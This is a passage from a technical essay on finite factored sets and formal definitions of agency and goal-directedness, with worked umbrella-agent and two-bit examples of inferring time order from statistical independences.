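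The factors alone still don't show whether it is an agent. If we gave a rock the same six factors, k would be in its history too, because the model would contain worlds where the rock responds to k. Only the probabilities, or an experiment, would show that the rock never responds to k.

### What the test assumes about variables

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the right decisions and goals, assuming that agents respond optimally to every intervention and that only decisions have mechanisms that respond in this way. The proof also takes the variables as given. If the modeller leaves out a goal, the procedure labels the causes of that goal as goals instead. Kenton (2024), in *Discovering Agents (Abstract Reprint)*, qualifies the original abstract's statement of the result by adding "given a set of variables and under certain assumptions".

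The number of agents the procedure finds can also depend on the choice of variables. In actor-critic learning, where one component chooses actions and another estimates how good they are, it finds two agents with detailed variables and one with coarser variables. Kenton and colleagues regard both descriptions as accurate. But if a human and a robot share exactly the same goal, the procedure wrongly merges them into one agent, so it would have trouble with well-aligned teams.

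They also advise modellers to choose variables that are logically independent, so that no value of one rules out a value of another. The factors of a factored space meet this requirement by definition. A detailed variable and a coarse version of it never meet it. Garrabrant turned to partitions to handle such pairs.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, raise a more basic objection. We can write the same causal model with or without labelling some of its variables as mechanisms. For the mouse, the procedure finds an agent in the labelled version and none in the other. They propose instead to measure how well the hypothesis that a system is pursuing a goal predicts its behaviour. For every level of success that is possible, they take the most random policy that achieves it. The score is how much better the best of these policies predicts the system than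 a uniform guess does:

score = max over π of E[log π(action | what the system sees) − log(1 / number of options)].

Suppose the umbrella agent's goal is to have its umbrella match the weather. With the earlier figures, it succeeds 90.5% of the time. The most random policy with that success rate matches the weather with probability 0.905 in rain and in dry weather alike, and using natural logarithms, the score is

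0.905 × ln 0.905 + 0.095 × ln 0.095 + ln 2 ≈ 0.38.

An agent that decides by tossing a fair coin scores 0, and one that always matches the weather scores ln 2, or about 0.69. An agent that carries its umbrella only in dry weather also scores 0.69, because the measure counts reliably failing at a goal as much as reliably achieving it.

This measure gives degrees of goal-directedness and doesn't require labelled mechanisms, but it still depends on which variables we choose. If the left tank is clean and the right one is dirty, we can predict the tap water perfectly by supposing that the tanks "want" the water to be clean exactly when the valve points left, so the tanks get the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if we measure it against its own actions, which they avoid by choosing goal variables that exclude the actions.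 They suggest treating a score as the evidence that a particular set of variables provides, so a low score may only mean that we chose the wrong variables.

### Is agency relative to a description?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that every measurement of agency requires such choices. They require an agent to have a boundary, be the source of its actions, have a goal, and adapt what it does to what it encounters. An observer has to decide how to apply each condition. For example, the observer can count a stick that a person is holding as part of the person or not. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could count as having the goal of doing so. The observer can call a fixed policy adaptive because it responds to its inputs, or not adaptive because it always responds to them in the same way.

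The examples are good evidence that an observer has to choose something. Abel and colleagues also call the choices arbitrary, which the examples don't show, since some choices may predict a system's behaviour much better than others. They mention predictive power as one possible way to select a frame, and leave a mathematical definition of frames to later work. A factored space could supply part of that definition, because it specifies the variables and lets us check a boundary, but it provides no standard for what counts as a goal or as adapting.

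*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) distinguishes "agenthood" from "agency". Agenthood is the existence of a stable unit with an inside, an outside and well-defined actions. Such a unit has agency if different actions available to it lead to different futures outside it. The paper measures agency by channel capacity, which is roughly the largest amount of information that the choice of actions could carry about what happens next. A system with only one possible action scores zero, even if it appears very active.

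Channel capacity doesn't involve goals, so it depends heavily on what we count as an action. If the valve points left and we treat the contents of the left tank as an action, the tanks have a capacity of one bit. The paper warns against a similar mistake, treating a schedule fixed from outside as a choice. We therefore need to know that something is choosing before we measure how much difference its choices make.

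A more demanding approach is to look inside the system. *Agent*, a research group's summary of the model behind its work, requires an agent to have a boundary, channels for input and output, a model of the world, a representation of values, and some mechanism, such as planning, that uses these to choose actions. The parts needn't be cleanly separate, and a system can have this structure to varying degrees. On this account, an umbrella agent that looks up its response in a two-line table is much less of an agent than one that works out the same response from its beliefs and its dislike of getting wet.

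Adding such an interior to a factored space can mean that the agent no longer observes the weather by Garrabrant's definition, although the agent with the two-line table does. Suppose the agent carries its umbrella in rain only if it believes that umbrellas work and doesn't forget, and carries it in dry weather only if it has the same belief and is feeling cautious. The belief is now in the history of both responses. On a dry day, it affects whether the agent carries the umbrella, so the response to rain is no longer orthogonal to W. Splitting the policy differently doesn't help, because neither piece could depend on the belief, while the policy as a whole does. The agent observes the weather again if we condition on the belief.

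## Checking the factorisation against data

So far the modeller has supplied the factors. Garrabrant also wanted to infer from a record of what happened which questions are basic and which come before others. For the umbrella agent, the record might list the weather and whether the agent carried its umbrella on each of several thousand days. It can't list both of the agent's responses, r and d, because nobody sees both on the same day. A method that only factorised the four recorded outcomes would therefore never find the eight-world model.

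He looks instead for a factored space model of the data, which consists of a factored space, whose factors may be hidden, and a function O from its worlds to the outcomes an observer would record. Garrabrant and colleagues add a condition, under which the pair is a model of a distribution P if we can give the factors independent probabilities so that, for every outcome o, the worlds that O sends to o have a total probability of P(o). The eight-world table meets this condition for the umbrella agent's four outcomes.

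If the data have one model, they have infinitely many, since we can always add another factor that O ignores. Garrabrant therefore looks for statements about time that hold in all of these models, rather than trying to find the right one.

### From independences to an order

The method has three steps:

1. For partitions X, Y and Z of the outcomes, test whether X and Y are independent given Z.
2. Record each independence as a claim that X and Y are orthogonal given Z in the underlying model, and each dependence as a claim that they aren't. Garrabrant calls the resulting list an orthogonality database.
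3. Conclude that X is before Y if the history of Y strictly contains the history of X in every model that satisfies the whole list.

Orthogonal partitions are independent whatever the factors' probabilities, so a genuine dependence between two partitions proves that they aren't orthogonal. Partitions that aren't orthogonal can still be independent by coincidence, so inferring orthogonality from independence requires an assumption.

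Extra claims can only rule out models, so they never overturn a conclusion. A proof can therefore use a few claims and ignore the rest.

### Two bits

Suppose we observe two bits with these probabilities:

| Outcome | Probability | First bit, X | Second bit, Y | Do the bits match? M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1% | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 01 | 9% | 0 | 1 | no |
| 10 | 81% | 1 | 0 | no |
| 11 | 9% | 1 | 1 | yes |

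M is whether the two bits match, which is equivalent to their exclusive-or. The first bit is 0 with probability 10%, and the bits match with probability 10%. Both happen only in the outcome 00, which has probability 1%. This equals 10% × 10%, and one such equation is enough to show that two yes-or-no variables are independent, so X and M are independent. X and Y are not independent, because the second bit is 0 with probability 82%, and independence would give 00 a probability of 8.2% instead of 1%.

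If we take X and M to be orthogonal, the rest of the argument concerns only their histories:

1. Y and M together determine X, so every factor in h(X) is in h(Y) or h(M).
2. No factor is in both h(X) and h(M), so every factor in h(X) is in h(Y).
3. X and Y together determine M, so by the same reasoning every factor in h(M) is in h(Y).
4. The bits sometimes match and sometimes don't, so h(M) contains at least one factor. That factor is in h(Y) but not in h(X).

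So h(Y) strictly contains h(X), and the first bit is strictly before the second. This holds however many hidden factors the model has.

We could conclude much less from a causal graph over X and Y alone. The two bits are dependent, so there might be an arrow from X to Y, an arrow from Y to X, or a hidden common cause. In the talk that MIRI transcribed, Garrabrant argues that starting from a given list of variables has kept people from asking whether X is independent of the exclusive-or.

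The contrast slightly understates what graphs can do. If we add M as a third node, a graph with arrows from X and M into Y fits all the independences, and the usual rules for orienting arrows would rule out an arrow from Y to X. Factored spaces have the advantage of including M among the variables from the start, along with every other partition. If we added every partition to a graph, many nodes would be exact functions of others, and the usual methods would fail.

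The idea also has precedents. Garrabrant and colleagues cite a method by Ciarán Lee and Robert Spekkens that uses independences between functions of variables, but it only covers the case of two yes-or-no variables. A reader of MIRI's transcript pointed out a similar technique for numerical variables. If we subtract a suitable multiple of X from Y and what remains is independent of X, then Y is probably downstream of X.

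### Rain before umbrellas

The agent in the earlier example does the wrong thing on 10% of days, whatever the weather. If it rains on 30% of days, rainy days with the umbrella make up 27% of the record, rainy days without it 3%, dry days with it 7% and dry days without it 63%. Rain is independent of whether the agent's choice matches the weather, but not of whether the agent carries the umbrella. We can then use the two-bit argument to infer that rain comes before carrying, although the record contains no clock times.

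The argument doesn't work for the more realistic agent, whose error rate depends on the weather, because we then have no independence to start from. Rain is still before carrying in the eight-world model, but we can't infer this from the record.

One reader of MIRI's transcript made the same point about car ownership on Monday and Tuesday. Whether someone owns a car on Monday is independent of whether their status is the same on both days only if non-owners acquire cars at exactly the rate at which owners lose them. Garrabrant replied that he had never claimed the converse, that X must be independent of the exclusive-or of X and Y whenever X is before Y. His reply is fair, but it means that the two-bit result covers few real cases.

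With more variables, we can also use conditional independences. Garrabrant gives an example with three bits, which we can read as rain, the agent's umbrella and a neighbour's umbrella. The list of claims is:

- Rain is orthogonal to whether the agent's umbrella matches the weather.
- Given whether the agent carries its umbrella, the neighbour's umbrella is orthogonal both to rain and to matching.
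- Without that information, the neighbour's umbrella is orthogonal to neither.
- The agent's umbrella doesn't fully determine the neighbour's.

It follows that rain is before the agent's umbrella, which is before the neighbour's. Rain affects the neighbour's umbrella, but only through the agent's. So in some circumstances, what the neighbour does depends on whether the agent carries its umbrella. In those circumstances, any factor that can change what the agent does can also change what the neighbour does. The neighbour's history therefore contains the agent's, and it has at least one further factor because the agent's umbrella doesn't fully determine the neighbour's.

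A causal graph over the three bits alone couldn't give this order, because it would imply the same independences whether its arrows ran from rain to agent to neighbour, in the opposite direction, or from the agent to both of the others.

To show that the claims are consistent, Garrabrant builds a model with twelve worlds for the eight outcomes. In the umbrella version, the factors are the weather, whether the agent's umbrella matches it, and the neighbour's habit (always carry, never carry, or copy the agent). An observer who sees both the agent and the neighbour with umbrellas can't tell whether the neighbour is copying.

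It is less clear what we can conclude from such an order. In another example from the same discussion, Bob looks inside ten envelopes and tosses a coin. Depending on the coin, he tells Alice the contents of either the first three envelopes or the next three. Alice's knowledge depends only on the coin and six of the envelopes, so it is strictly before Bob's, even though she learned it from him. Asked what a scientist could infer from "before", Garrabrant said he didn't have a great answer. One of his suggestions was that if X is before Y, and both are nodes in a causal graph of the situation with no exact functions and no coincidental independences, then the graph has a path from X to Y.

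### Colour and grue

The same reasoning gives a way to prefer some concepts to others. Suppose a symbol is either 0 or 1 and either green or blue. Adapting an example by the philosopher Nelson Goodman, Garrabrant calls a symbol "grue" if it is a green 0 or a blue 1, and "bleen" if it is a blue 0 or a green 1. These concepts seem artificial, but it is hard to say why, because someone brought up with grue and bleen could define green as "a grue 0 or a bleen 1", just as we define grue in terms of colour and number.

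The frequencies can break this symmetry. Suppose 10% of symbols are 0 and, independently, 10% are green. Then 1% are green 0s, 9% are blue 0s, 81% are blue 1s and 9% are green 1s. This is the two-bit table again, with the number as the first bit and grue (0) or bleen (1) as the second. The bits match exactly when the symbol is green.

Someone who started with number and grue would find them correlated. If they then tried the exclusive-or of the two, they would reinvent colour and find it independent of number. Number and colour are both strictly before grue, which Garrabrant takes to mean that they are more primitive. This ordering depends on how the symbols are produced. If a different machine chose number and grue independently, with unequal probabilities, colour would be the derived concept.

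This matters for agents because the tests for agency depend heavily on which variables we choose. For the umbrella agent with the constant error rate, the method picks out rain and matching as primitive and carrying as derived. We can therefore learn from the record that whether the agent makes a mistake varies separately from the weather. In the earlier discussion of boundaries, we had to work this out from a description of the agent.

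Garrabrant told Filan that something similar might help us understand what an AI system is optimising for. A neural network's individual neurons may be related to its real variables as grue is to colour. Filan replied that finding good concepts is a different problem from finding the concepts that a system uses. An agent could well think in terms of grue, and the frequencies of symbols would not reveal this.

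### Independences that are coincidences

The two-bit argument relies on the assumption that X and M are independent because they depend on separate factors. But the same table could arise if the second bit came first and influenced the first bit. Suppose the second bit is 0 with probability 82%, and the first bit is then 0 with probability 1/82 if the second is 0 and 1/2 if it is 1. This gives exactly 1%, 9%, 81% and 9%. No amount of data on the two bits could rule out this account. The method rejects it because almost any small change to the three numbers would destroy the independence of X and M. Inference with causal graphs relies on a similar assumption.

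The assumption is least plausible when probabilities are exactly one half. One reader of MIRI's transcript suggested the questions "Is this person above the median height?" and "Is this person above the median age?". Suppose 30% of people are above both medians, 30% are below both, and 20% are in each of the two mixed groups. The answers match for 60% of people, and half of those people are above the median height, the same share as in the whole population. Height is therefore independent of whether the answers match, and so is age, by the same calculation. The two-bit argument would then put height before age and also age before height. This happens whatever the correlation between height and age, because each question splits the population in half.

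A complete list of claims would reveal the problem, because no factored space satisfies all of them. The same happens in the earlier case of four equally likely worlds, where by the same argument rain, carrying and matching would each come strictly before the other two. This contradiction implies that at least one independence is a coincidence, but we can't tell from it which one.

Garrabrant suggested adding symmetries to factored spaces to handle such cases. A symmetry can swap two factors or two parts of the same factor, and a distribution fits only if the swap leaves it unchanged. In the example he gave Filan, any two bits of a five-bit string can be swapped, so all five must have the same probability of being 1. If we instead allow heads and tails to be swapped on each of two coins, both coins must be fair. Only the uniform distribution then fits, so the model accounts for all three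 independences without treating them as accidents.

The drawback is that an independence could then come from either orthogonality or symmetry, so we could no longer infer orthogonality directly from an independence. The theorem that justified the method would not apply in its present form.

### Too few trials

Even without exact coincidences, it takes a lot of data to recognise an independence. In the earlier example of two coins, where the second lands heads 51% of the time, the chance that the coins differ is 49% if the first lands heads and 51% if it lands tails. If the first coin is fair, it takes about 10,000 trials, or 27 years at one trial a day, before this gap is twice its standard error.

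Systems that mix thoroughly are harder to check. In the discussion on MIRI's transcript, Garrabrant described a system of two cells in which, at each step, the first cell stays the same and the second becomes the exclusive-or of the two. If each cell independently starts at 0 with probability 10%, the two-bit table gives the probabilities after one step. We can then recover the second cell's starting state, which is the answer to M. A reader objected that in a large system that has run for a long time, almost everything looks independent of almost everything else. Garrabrant answered that these independences would be only approximate. That helps if we know the exact probabilities, but a finite record may not let us distinguish approximate independence from exact independence.

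Filan asked how someone could apply the method to their own life, which they can't rerun many times. Garrabrant said the method makes most sense for a trial you can repeat an enormous number of times, and that for embedded agents he mainly wanted to use factored spaces to build models, not to infer them.

The umbrella agent could treat each day as a trial only if its days are alike and don't influence one another. If its policy never changes, r and d stay constant throughout the record, so neither shows up as a source of variation. An agent that faces the five-and-ten problem once has no record. Garrabrant allows the probabilities to be degrees of belief instead of frequencies, but an agent is likely to assign equal probabilities to many alternatives, which would reintroduce the coincidences.

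The record may also leave out some days. If a neighbour writes down only the days when the agent carries its umbrella, the weather and the policy will be dependent in the record even though they are orthogonal. Garrabrant suggests allowing for this by leaving O undefined in some worlds, which permits more models and so supports fewer conclusions.

### Can a computer do the inference?

A complete list of claims covers every choice of three partitions. With four outcomes there are 15 partitions and 15³ = 3,375 such choices. With eight outcomes there are 4,140 partitions and about 71 billion choices.

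In 2021, Garrabrant left open whether any algorithm can always determine if a given order follows from a given list. If the order doesn't follow, a program that checks larger and larger models will eventually find one that satisfies the list but violates the order. If it does follow, no such model exists, so the program needs a rule for when to stop searching.

Garrabrant explained in the discussion on MIRI's transcript that a stopping point must exist. For any finite set of outcomes, there are only finitely many patterns of overlap among the histories, so models beyond some size add nothing new. The hard part is calculating that size. Someone working on the theory later said they were writing up the decidability question, but the 2024 paper by Garrabrant and colleagues contains no decidability result, and the question still appears to be open in the published literature.

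### More than one factorisation

All of this assumes there is one underlying factored space to find. In *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022), Garrabrant wrote that finite factored sets had largely been about discovering "the one true underlying factorization", and that he no longer expected things to be so simple. He thought one might need several frames at once, such as one that divides the world into physical organisms and another that divides it into algorithms or memes, with no finer factorisation that combines them.

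In the umbrella example, suppose it rains on 30% of days and the agent tosses a fair coin to decide whether to carry its umbrella. Rain is then independent of carrying, and also of whether the umbrella matches the weather. We can take rain and carrying as the factors and derive matching, or take rain and matching as the factors and derive carrying. Both factorisations fit the record exactly, but no factored space can include both, for the same reason as with four equally likely worlds.

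Here we could choose between them by experiment. If we bias the coin so that the agent carries its umbrella 60% of the time, carrying stays independent of rain but matching doesn't. In the cases that worry Garrabrant, we might have good reasons to keep both frames.

Much of the theory would still apply. The definitions of history, orthogonality, observation and counterfactuals all start from a given factorisation, so we can use them within each frame. An individual inference also holds in any frame where the claims used in its proof are true. For example, the first bit is before the second in every frame where X and M are orthogonal and M has more than one possible answer.

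But there would no longer be a single order of time. With the fair coin, carrying is strictly before matching in one frame and strictly after it in the other. We would also be wrong to put every independence into one list and look for a model that satisfies them all. We would first have to sort the claims by frame, and the theory has no rule for doing that or for translating a conclusion from one frame into another.
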